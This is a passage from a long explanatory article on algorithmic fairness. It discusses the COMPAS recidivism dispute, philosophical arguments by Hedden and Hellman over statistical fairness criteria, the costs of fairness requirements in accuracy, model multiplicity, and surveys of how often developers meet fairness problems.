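For a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, so the theorem rules out an approximately fair score only if base rates differ by more than about 32 percentage points. For a tolerance of 1%, the limit is about 10 points. Even when the difference is below these limits, a score this close to fair may not exist for a particular pair of groups.

The theorem still allows a developer to satisfy one criterion alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro, for instance, gave methods for achieving equalised odds, though these usually sacrifice some accuracy. The theorem also doesn't establish which criterion to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they had no intention of recommending how to handle the conflict.

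### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial product that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It uses criminal records and the defendant's answers to a questionnaire, but not race. US courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, for *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years and concluded that the software was biased against Black people. The following figures use counts from an accompanying article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged.

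| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged by COMPAS. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones.

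Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the software satisfied predictive parity, which the last row roughly confirms. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race. ProPublica itself had reported the 63% and 59%, so the two sides agreed on the facts.

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute divided the same people by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (the false positive rate) but 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants it flagged (the false discovery rate). For White defendants, the figures are 23% and 41%, so they fare slightly worse on the second measure. The two rates are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its account of this dispute, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which is actually the false discovery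 rate.

Chouldechova's identity shows where the gap came from:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23

The first factor, p/(1 − p), was 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. So even with the same PPV and TPR for both races, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Base rates therefore explain much of the gap, but the actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, compared with 52% of white reoffenders).

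Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates persisted at a higher cut-off for flagging defendants than ProPublica's, which some critics said was too low. The imbalance must persist wherever predictive parity holds and base rates differ.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other ways. Among defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record of reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The regression applies ProPublica's standard of fairness by comparing the scores of defendants with the same outcome, so it is not separate evidence of bias. Calibration instead compares how often defendants with the same score reoffend.

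The base rates are the more serious source of uncertainty because they measure arrests and charges rather than offenses. If police are more likely to arrest Black people who offend than others, the true difference in offending is smaller than 12 points. A score calibrated to arrests would then overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it lowers the positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay the same. So the mistake barely affected ProPublica's main charge, and it made the vendor's product look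 more reliable than it was.

DWP doesn't publish false positive rates by nationality, but the same arithmetic gives an estimate of how they compare. If fraud is rare among both UK and non-UK nationals, nearly everyone in each group is honest. Non-UK nationals received 2.27 times as many flags per head, and the flags were about equally reliable for both groups, so an honest non-UK national must have been roughly 2.3 times as likely as an honest UK national to have a payment held up. The model therefore passes Northpointe's fairness test but fails ProPublica's.

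### Are the criteria requirements of fairness at all?

A conflict between two criteria is a moral problem only if both matter morally. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects that people who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" take it for granted that both do, and argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that, of eleven statistical criteria, all but calibration fail as requirements of fairness.

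He does so by describing an obviously fair predictor and checking which criteria it violates. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

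| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

All of the eleven criteria except calibration fail, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Yet nobody has suffered because of which room they were in. Room B has more coins close to 50–50, which are hard to predict, so even the best possible predictor makes more mistakes there.

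A single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not a requirement of fairness, so Hedden's argument succeeds on its own terms. If fairness does not require equal error rates, their conflict with calibration doesn't prove that fairness is impossible. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness, but adds that the best remedy may be to change how an organisation uses the predictions, or to pursue wider social reform, rather than to change the predictor.

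The main objection is that rooms are not like races, because nobody has oppressed the people of Room B, and being in Room B doesn't affect which coin a person gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Grant's argument that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show a lender that she is reliable. According to a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and some of the criteria might be necessary for them.

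Hedden anticipated much of this, and says that his case needn't be realistic to make a logical point. A bigger difficulty for anyone checking a real system is that an unfair predictor can pass the one test he keeps, calibration. If the predictor ignores the labels in Room B and gives everyone there a score of 0.5, it is still calibrated, because half of them get heads. But if everyone who scores above 0.55 wins a prize, nobody in Room B can win, not even the people with 0.6 coins. Similarly, a lender could assess one group's applicants individually, give everyone in the other group that group's average score, and remain calibrated. Hedden concedes that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers behind the work on arrest labels, made a similar point in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, saying that calibration is generally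 desirable but provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

Calibration also depends on which groups one compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Hu's objection that an imperfect score can't be calibrated for every group to which people belong. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who took the label at face value would have overestimated the women's risk.

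Sometimes a predictor can be calibrated only by using group membership. Hedden describes a version in which people's coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in Room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in Room B a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor can tell these people apart only by using their room. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership than give up calibration.

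### Hellman's case for looking at errors

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from a distinction between belief and action. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find against John if Bill is suing him for damages, but acquit him if he is on trial for a crime, because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly making him pay.

In her view, predictive parity helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant, but fairness is usually about what the judge then does. That decision depends on how one weighs false positives against false negatives, and a fair system should weigh them the same way for every group. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the Broward County data, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants, so the software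 appears to have erred toward caution with Black defendants and toward leniency with White defendants.

Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading, because COMPAS can apply one cut-off to everyone and still produce different ratios. The ratios can differ because each covers the whole group, including people whose cases are clear. If the available information puts more of a group's members at high risk, COMPAS will flag more of them, both rightly and wrongly. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspicion, not as unfair in themselves.

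She thinks the suspicion should lead to checks on whether the data are biased, as arrest records may be, and whether the system is "compounding injustice". Suppose people who left school early reoffend more often, and many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A model that uses schooling may be accurate, but using it means treating those defendants worse because of a past wrong done to them.

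Hedden's rooms don't refute this position, because Hellman never claimed that every alarm was genuine. The ratios of 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B are a false alarm. But a difference in base rates is enough to set off the alarm, as in the example with two groups of 1,000, where the ratios are 1 and 0.25. An auditor who already knows the base rates therefore learns little from the ratios about whether biased data caused the difference. Hellman's sensible but modest answer is that the ratios make the consequences for people visible, which is a reason to spend money on checking the data.

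Her measure can also miss large differences in error rates between groups. If both error rates are 40% in one group and 10% in the other, the ratio is 1 in each group, even though both kinds of mistake are four times as common in the first. A test that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Lazar and Stone would do better here. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

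Hellman's preferred remedy is to make algorithms more accurate, if necessary by letting them use race to determine which other facts are informative. Housing instability, for instance, may predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black ones. In the example, raising the TPR and PPV from 80% to 90% halves the number of wrongful flags in both groups. But the error ratios stay at 1 and 0.25, so her own measure does not reflect the improvement.

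The line between belief and action is also less sharp than Hellman suggests. If a score overstates the risk of one group, a judge who applies the same cut-off to everyone will jail members of that group who are less dangerous than others who go free. She accepts that unequal accuracy can be unfair, but says whether it is depends on the direction of the errors. For example, an exam that measures men's knowledge less well than women's may give some men better grades than they deserve.

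Beigang, another philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, tries to avoid the conflict by comparing people who are matched on everything except the protected trait. Matching would remove much of the difference in base rates, and so much of the conflict. But someone has to decide which traits to match on. If a bank matches Black and White applicants on income, it treats their difference in income as irrelevant to fairness, and critics who see low income as partly a product of racism will reject that.

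Hedden and Hellman both think that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but neither thinks they prove it. They disagree about whether an organisation that has achieved calibration has met a requirement of fairness or has only learned what to believe.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Mayson and Grant both note that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair if a flag leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. Calibration therefore deserves priority in cancer screening, whereas false positive rates matter more in fraud checks, where errors harm honest people. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) argue that no single definition of fairness suits every use, so in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* they built a flowchart to help developers choose a measure by context.

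## What a fairness requirement costs in accuracy

An organisation that has chosen a fairness measure still has to find out how satisfying it would affect accuracy. Researchers have found anything from a clear loss of accuracy to no loss at all, and in one large study accuracy and fairness improved together. The results differ partly because of how a threshold works.

### Why a single threshold gets the most value

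Suppose a correct flag is worth b to an organisation and a wrong flag costs it c. If a person has probability p of having the property, flagging them is worth, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c.

This is positive whenever p is above c/(b + c). The organisation's total is the sum of these amounts over everyone it flags, so it does best by flagging everyone above that threshold and nobody below it. The person's group doesn't appear in the formula, so the best threshold is the same for all groups. Any fairness requirement that changes which people the organisation flags must lower the total.

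Suppose a correct flag saves a welfare agency £300 and a wrong one costs it £100. The best threshold for flagging is then a risk of 100/(300 + 100), or 25%. The agency has accurate risk scores for 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| Risk score | Average value of a flag | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£60 | 400 | 600 |
| 20% | −£20 | 200 | 200 |
| 30% | £20 | 200 | 100 |
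| 50% | £100 | 200 | 100 |

With a 25% threshold, the agency flags 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B, for a total value of £36,000. To achieve demographic parity, it could stop flagging the 200 members of Group A who score 30%, or start flagging the 200 members of Group B who score 20%. Either change would cost £4,000, or 11% of the total.

Under the first option, a person with a 30% score is checked in Group B but not in Group A. Under the second, the same is true of a person with a 20% score. Unless the agency flags everybody or nobody, it can equalise the two rates only by treating some people with the same score differently. This affects only people near the threshold, and the other 1,800 get the same decision as before.

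Real scores usually vary more finely than in this table. Flagging a person exactly at the threshold neither helps nor hurts the agency, so the first few changes to who is flagged cause almost no loss and later ones cause more. If scores are spread evenly around the threshold, closing half the gap causes only about a quarter of the loss that closing all of it would. An organisation that wants smaller disparities but doesn't insist on equality may therefore achieve them with fairly little loss.

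The derivation assumes that b and c are the same for everyone. If a delayed payment does more harm to people without savings, and the agency counts that harm, it should set a higher threshold for them even without a fairness requirement. An agency that counts only its own expenses will make c too small and check too many honest people. Part of the loss it records from treating them better then comes from leaving that harm out of c.

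### The frontier

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved the single-threshold result. They also proved that if a decision-maker must equalise flag rates or false positive rates, the best rule is a separate threshold for each group. The conflict can arise even when base rates are equal, a case the impossibility theorems leave open. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at very high risk, a single high threshold will flag more of that group's members.

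A decision rule is on the frontier between fairness and value to the organisation if no other rule is better on one without being worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, showed that for a wide range of group fairness measures, every rule on this frontier applies group-specific thresholds to people's true probabilities.

This holds whatever technique the developer uses, whether altering the training data, adding a fairness penalty during training, or adjusting the finished scores. The closer any of these methods gets to the frontier, the more it will behave like a set of group thresholds. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained model that had no access to the group variable but still applied different thresholds to the groups through proxies. A developer who removes the group variable and adds a fairness penalty may therefore believe that the system applies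 one rule to everyone when in effect it doesn't.

For some fairness measures, the frontier includes rules that select people below a cut-off instead of above it. Within one group, a lender following such a rule would prefer the applicants least likely to repay. The group averages would meet the requirement, but the reliable applicants in that group would have good reason to complain. A rule on the frontier is efficient by the chosen measure, but that doesn't make the measure sensible.

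A developer who knows how the true probabilities are distributed in each group can, in principle, estimate the frontier by trying many pairs of thresholds, without building a new model. Wilms and Heitz tested four million rules this way for two artificial groups. With real data, the developer has to estimate these distributions, so the frontier is uncertain.

### From bail decisions to public services

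Corbett-Davies and colleagues also measured the loss in accuracy, using the Broward County records ProPublica had collected. They trained a new model that didn't use race to predict whether 3,377 Black and White defendants would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then simulated a court that detains the riskiest 30%.

With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. The researchers then found the best thresholds under three fairness requirements, keeping the number of detainees fixed.

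| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

For years people have cited these figures as evidence that fairness greatly reduces accuracy, though they come from a small dataset in one county and count arrests as crimes. They still show a real tension, because each requirement meant detaining some lower-risk people and releasing the same number of higher-risk ones.

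Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, got a very different result. They studied four programmes that could not help every person or project in need. Three were joint projects with government agencies. The fourth was a hypothetical programme built on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

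| Programme | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to prevent a return to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | 12% | White and non-White people |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings and similar housing, San Jose | 500 properties | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students likely to drop out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | 25% | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
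| Help for classroom projects unlikely to be funded, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

The researchers wanted each programme to reach the same share of those in need in every group, which means equal true positive rates. Before any adjustment, the true positive rate in Johnson County was about 50% higher for White people, and the gap among students in El Salvador was larger. For each programme, the researchers chose a threshold for each group using one period's data and tested the thresholds on a later period, as an agency would have to do.

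The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and in all four programmes the positive predictive value changed by no more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. Statistical tests found no significant difference, but with only five to ten test periods per programme they could easily have missed a small one, so the size of the change is better evidence than the lack of significance.

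In Johnson County, the researchers also tried a more elaborate approach, combining the most accurate model for each group. This did no better overall and did worse for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population. With so few cases, a model may look best for a group by chance.

### Why the costs differ

Part of the contrast comes from reporting the results in different units. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 150 would commit a violent crime if released. A court detains 300 people, including 80 of the 150, and the other 70 commit violent crimes. If a fairness requirement raises that 70 by 9%, to about 76, and the court still detains 300 people, the share of detainees who would have committed a violent crime falls from 27% to 25%. A 9% rise in violent crime and a two-point fall in predictive value can therefore describe the same change. The Broward County result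 may be closer to the others than it looks, though two points matter more when the mistakes are violent crimes.

The loss also depends on the fairness measure. Requiring equal true positive rates still allows a programme to give more places to a group with more need, whereas demographic parity doesn't. In Broward County, demographic parity caused the largest loss of the three requirements, and the mildest one, which compared only people with similar records, caused less than half as much.

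The number of places may also affect how much accuracy is lost. El Salvador had room for about 3% of the students in its yearly cohort, while the simulated court detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that people near the top of a ranked list are mostly true cases, so a programme can swap members of one group for members of another without losing many true cases. Further down the list, true cases become less common and the thresholds have to move further. This explanation is plausible but not established. When they varied the number of places in Johnson County, predictive value barely differed between the adjusted and unadjusted lists at any length they tried.

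They also expect a greater loss of accuracy where a model predicts much better for one group than for another. To reach enough people in the poorly predicted group, the programme would have to include many who don't need help. Sparse or incomplete records could therefore create a disparity and also increase the accuracy lost in removing it.

Even in these four programmes, the adjustment meant treating people near the thresholds unequally. An agency that is free to do this may think the result well worth it, but one that must apply a single threshold can't get the same result this way, however small the loss of accuracy.

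### When accuracy and fairness improve together

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) also examines what happens when an organisation improves a weak model, using property taxes in the United States. Local governments there estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. Owners of cheap homes tend to pay too much because officials overestimate the value of cheap homes and underestimate that of expensive ones. This pattern appeared in 98% of counties.

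Much of the overtaxation of cheap homes comes from poor data. An assessor who knows only a home's size and age can't tell whether it has a ruined kitchen or a fine view, so the estimated value stays close to the average for similar homes. Better data lets the assessor value these homes differently, which helps the owners of cheap homes who were paying too much.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee this, however. Smith and colleagues measured fairness by whether estimates fall short of, or exceed, sale prices as homes get more expensive, with prices on a logarithmic scale. For two models, A and B, with the same average prediction, the gain in fairness from switching to B is proportional to

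(Var_B − Var_A) + (MSE_A − MSE_B).

Here Var is the variance of the predictions, and MSE is the mean squared error. If B is more accurate and its predictions are at least as spread out as A's, B must also be fairer. A trade-off arises only if B's predictions are less spread out by enough to outweigh its gain in accuracy.

The study used records of 26 million property sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of counties. The first of its two experiments compared a model that used three features of a property with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in all but one of those 908.

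The second experiment started from the estimates officials used and added public census data on neighbourhoods, including income and education but not race. It covered 1,619 counties in states without legal caps on how fast assessments can rise. Both measures changed significantly in only 238 of these counties. They improved together in 229 and moved in opposite directions in nine.

Property tax appeals can improve accuracy at the expense of fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually makes the records more accurate by correcting an overestimate. But the corrections mostly go to rich owners, which can make the tax system as a whole less fair.

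The findings of Corbett-Davies and colleagues and Smith and colleagues are compatible because the two studies started from different points. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built the best model they could from the available Broward County data and asked what would be lost by moving along the frontier. Smith and colleagues studied property tax assessment, which mostly began well short of the frontier. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, the statistical tools that usually give the most accurate estimates. New data also moves the frontier itself, because it allows better predictions than any model could make without it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a county that had already made these improvements might still face a trade-off.

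Their definition of fairness is also more likely to agree with accuracy. If every estimate matched the sale price, the estimates would be perfectly accurate and the tax would be perfectly fair. By contrast, even a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

### Accurate according to which labels?

All of these measurements compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, an apparent trade-off may come from scoring the model against them.

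Suppose an employer considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past managers recognised all 50 in Group A but only 30 in Group B, and their judgements became the labels. The model in the first row reproduces those labels exactly. The other two models select 50 people from each group, but they choose the extra 20 from Group B differently.

| Model | Accuracy against the managers' labels | Accuracy against the truth |
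|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 90% |
| Finds the 20 overlooked applicants | 90% | 100% |
| Picks 20 more from Group B at random | 90% | about 86% |

Measured against the labels, the second model, which meets the fairness requirement, appears 10 points less accurate than the first. It is actually 10 points more accurate, but the employer can't discover this from its own records. The health-cost software is a real case of a model that looked accurate because its developers scored it on the wrong outcome.

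In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because if the label is a biased stand-in for what the organisation cares about, a fairness correction may bring the model closer to the real goal.

Some experiments support the mechanism. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), Wick and colleagues added bias to data that they had made fair, trained several models and tested them on both versions. They concluded that the trade-off was a false notion. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on people's guesses about how 856 real students would do, then tested the models against both the guesses and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate against the guesses but more accurate against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may contain some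 bias too, but few datasets have both kinds of label for the same people.

The argument needs at least two assumptions. First, the labels must be biased against the group that the correction helps. Second, the correction must find the right people as well as the right number. The third model in the table achieves demographic parity but is worse than the managers, because most of the 20 people it adds are unqualified. In this example, more than half of them would have to be truly qualified for the correction to improve accuracy. All but one of the fairness methods that Wick and colleagues tested failed when the bias came from which people were in the data rather than from how they were labelled.

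The main reply is that the threshold derivation also holds when the labels record the true outcome. If one group repays fewer of its loans, perhaps because its members lost more jobs in a recession, equal approval rates will cost the lender money however carefully it records repayment. The lender would lose this money even if a past injustice caused the difference, though that injustice may be a good reason to accept the loss.

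Cofone also argues that definitions such as equalised odds can't conflict with accuracy because they are built from error rates. This doesn't follow, because equalised odds requires error rates to be equal, not low, and sometimes the only way to equalise them is to make predictions worse for one group. Cofone is right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but calling it a myth is an overstatement.

It is usually hard to tell how much of a measured loss is real. In Broward County, some of the estimated extra crime may reflect biased arrests. The tax study has a similar problem, since buyers may pay less for a home because it's in a Black neighbourhood. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black areas up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that bringing tax estimates closer to sale prices would still help, because owners in those areas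 are now taxed on more than their homes would sell for.

Without an independent measure of the outcome, an organisation could dismiss any loss of accuracy from a fairness requirement as an effect of faulty labels, or use its accuracy figures to reject any complaint of bias.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Developers can often build many different models that predict about equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it is common when outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending. Two such models may get the same share of cases right but make their mistakes on different people, and so treat groups differently. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best model's error. It is named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

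Training only for accuracy does not select for the fairest model in this set. The first model a developer builds may therefore lie well inside the frontier, and a fairer one may be available with little or no loss of accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that US law should require firms to look for one.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much fairer a model might be made, using three standard datasets on German credit, American incomes and health insurance claims. Starting from a close-to-optimal model, they looked for the predictions they could reverse with the least loss of accuracy. Reversing the prediction for a person whose probability of the outcome is p lowers expected accuracy in proportion to |2p − 1|, which is zero at 50% and largest when the outcome is certain. So they began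 with the people closest to 50%.

Removing the whole gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the credit and health data and by just over two points on the income data. Models drawn at random from the same sets were much less fair than the fairest models in those sets.

These results also rely on what amount to group thresholds. If every error counts equally, b equals c and the best threshold is 50%. Reversing the predictions nearest to 50%, in opposite directions for the two groups, amounts to giving each group its own threshold. Dai and colleagues therefore found, as the derivation predicts, that moving along the frontier can reduce accuracy very little at first, and they used people's group membership to do it. They also note that ordinary training might never produce some of the models they counted.

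A developer who doesn't want to adjust decisions by group can instead train many models and keep the fairest one that is accurate enough. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version, which repeats the same training with different random choices. They propose a rule for when to stop, in response to sceptics who object that the search could go on forever because the next model might always be better. The developer decides in advance what a smaller disparity is worth and what it costs to train a model, and stops once the expected gain from one more model is below that cost.

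On public credit and housing data, each extra model after about 60 reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. This suggests that a search of this kind takes little effort but soon stops producing large gains. A fairer model may still exist, since different inputs or a different label might help more.

Random variation among models may not be enough to equalise true positive rates. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a large range of models, and every one favoured White people by a significant margin, so choosing among them would not have equalised the rates. Using separate thresholds for each group came close. A model chosen as the fairest of many also looks fair partly by chance, so a developer should measure its disparity again on fresh data.

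Whether a fairness requirement counts as reducing accuracy depends on how large a loss the organisation is willing to ignore. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several rules of thumb among US lenders. Some accept a fairer model if it performs within one or two percentage points of the current one, and others if the difference is within the margin of error. Some accept a less accurate model as long as it beats the version they used before. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest within a tolerance of 1% to 2%, according to interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). With a two-point tolerance, nearly all of the gap in the income data could be removed without a loss that counts, but with a half-point tolerance, much of it could not.

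Multiplicity also raises a problem of equal treatment for individuals. If two equally accurate models disagree about a loan applicant, the lender's choice of model decides the outcome, and the applicant can fairly call that arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes a proposal by Creel and Hellman that decision-makers pick at random from the set of good models, partly so that the same people aren't turned down everywhere. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a model picked at random may be much more discriminatory than the best one available. A lender could draw only from the fairest models in the set, but these may agree so often that the draw makes little difference to who is rejected.

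## How often developers report meeting the conflict

Researchers measured trade-offs in places like Broward County and El Salvador because they could get the data, so their results don't show how often a working developer has to choose between fairness and efficiency. Several groups have surveyed developers about fairness since 2018, but their percentages range from 14% to 90%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

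### Four different counts

In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, each building a model that helps make decisions about people, 30 teams compare the model's results across groups. Fifteen of those teams find a gap that worries them, and ten try to narrow it. In six of those ten projects, the repair maintains or improves the model's accuracy, perhaps because the gap came from a bad label. In the other four, narrowing the gap makes the predictions worse or the system more expensive to run.

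A researcher could truthfully report that 30% of these teams test for unfairness, that 15% have found a fairness problem, or that 4% have met a conflict between fairness and efficiency. If the researcher also asked the developers whether they would give up some accuracy to make a model fairer, perhaps 80% would say yes, including many who have never compared a model's results for two groups.

Only the 4% figure measures how often the conflict comes up, and it leaves out conflicts that nobody noticed. The 70 teams that made no comparison may have had many conflicts or none. Conflicts are also not necessarily rarer than fairness problems. A lender that required equal approval rates from the start, and accepted a weaker model to get them, might never record a fairness problem.

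### The question that surveys leave out

No published survey seems to have asked developers how many of their projects involved a conflict between fairness and efficiency, or whether their most recent project did. No one seems to have built a questionnaire on the tensions that Whittlestone and colleagues named in 2019, which include this conflict.

In the largest recent survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) asked 414 people in 43 countries about the ethical principles and regulations they knew, the practices they followed and the ways they reduced risks. The survey was not about the conflict between fairness and efficiency. The researchers recruited some respondents on forums such as Reddit and Kaggle, and others through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Because they could not select people by job on Prolific, they chose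 people in software-related industries who knew programming languages and used AI tools at least once a week. Some respondents used AI at work but did not develop it.

People who knew about government initiatives, especially the EU's AI Act, also tended to know more about ethical principles. But someone can know the principle of fairness well without ever calculating a false positive rate for two groups. A sample of 414 is large for this field, but questions about awareness don't measure how often developers meet the conflict.

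Two older surveys have the same limitation. *AI Ethics* (2022) asked 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries which principles mattered most and what made them hard to apply. Transparency, accountability and privacy ranked highest, and the most common difficulties were a lack of ethical knowledge, legal frameworks and monitoring bodies. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023) surveyed 100 practitioners about their awareness of AI ethics and the challenges they face. Baldwin and colleagues summarise that work together with a related literature review, and the trade-off they name among the obstacles is between a system's usefulness and its explainability.

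### Fairness problems that teams have found

The evidence is better on how many developers have come across a fairness problem of some kind. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and then surveyed 267 others. They sent the survey to contacts at more than 40 companies, asked them to pass it on to colleagues, and advertised it on social media and in online communities. Of the respondents who were asked whether their team had ever found fairness issues, or potential ones, in its products, 49% said yes.

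About half of the respondents who got this question reported a problem, which is about 31% of the full sample. Only 63% of respondents got the question, because the questionnaire branched according to earlier answers and not everyone finished it. If everyone who missed the question would have said yes, the share of the full sample would be 68%.

The wording is also broad. A team that had built 50 models and once found a potential issue in one of them would count the same as a team that found serious problems every year. Two colleagues could report the same incident. Many of the products also did not make decisions about people, such as whether to refuse someone a loan. In one interview, a developer described a fairness problem in an image-captioning system that labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which removed the stereotype but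 made the captions slightly less informative.

Of the respondents who said their team had found no fairness problems in its products, 80% suspected they might have missed some, and 55% thought such problems probably or definitely existed.

Only 21% of respondents said that their team had tried to fix a fairness problem. This is the survey's closest measure of how often developers meet the conflict, because a team usually learns the drawbacks of a repair by trying one. Unless the survey's branching hid many other attempts, about four-fifths of the sample had no such experience. Many respondents worried about the consequences of a repair, since 71% said that tools for understanding its side effects on users would be very or extremely useful. But their interest in these tools doesn't show that a repair had ever caused harm.

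*Technical challenges and perception* (Oldfield, 2023) repeated the UK survey to see what had changed. Oldfield advertised it to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, and 21 answered. A larger share of them had found fairness problems than in the original survey, but with so few respondents, each answer moves the result by about five percentage points. Her respondents also worked more often in finance and health care and came from smaller companies, so the difference between the surveys may not reflect a change over time.

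Oldfield ran a second survey, about attitudes to AI, which 101 people answered. About 19 of them worked on AI products, and nine of those (47%) had discovered fairness issues. That share is close to the original 49% but is only weak support for it. A random sample of 19 could produce the same result by chance if the true share were anywhere from about 25% to 70%, and this sample wasn't random.

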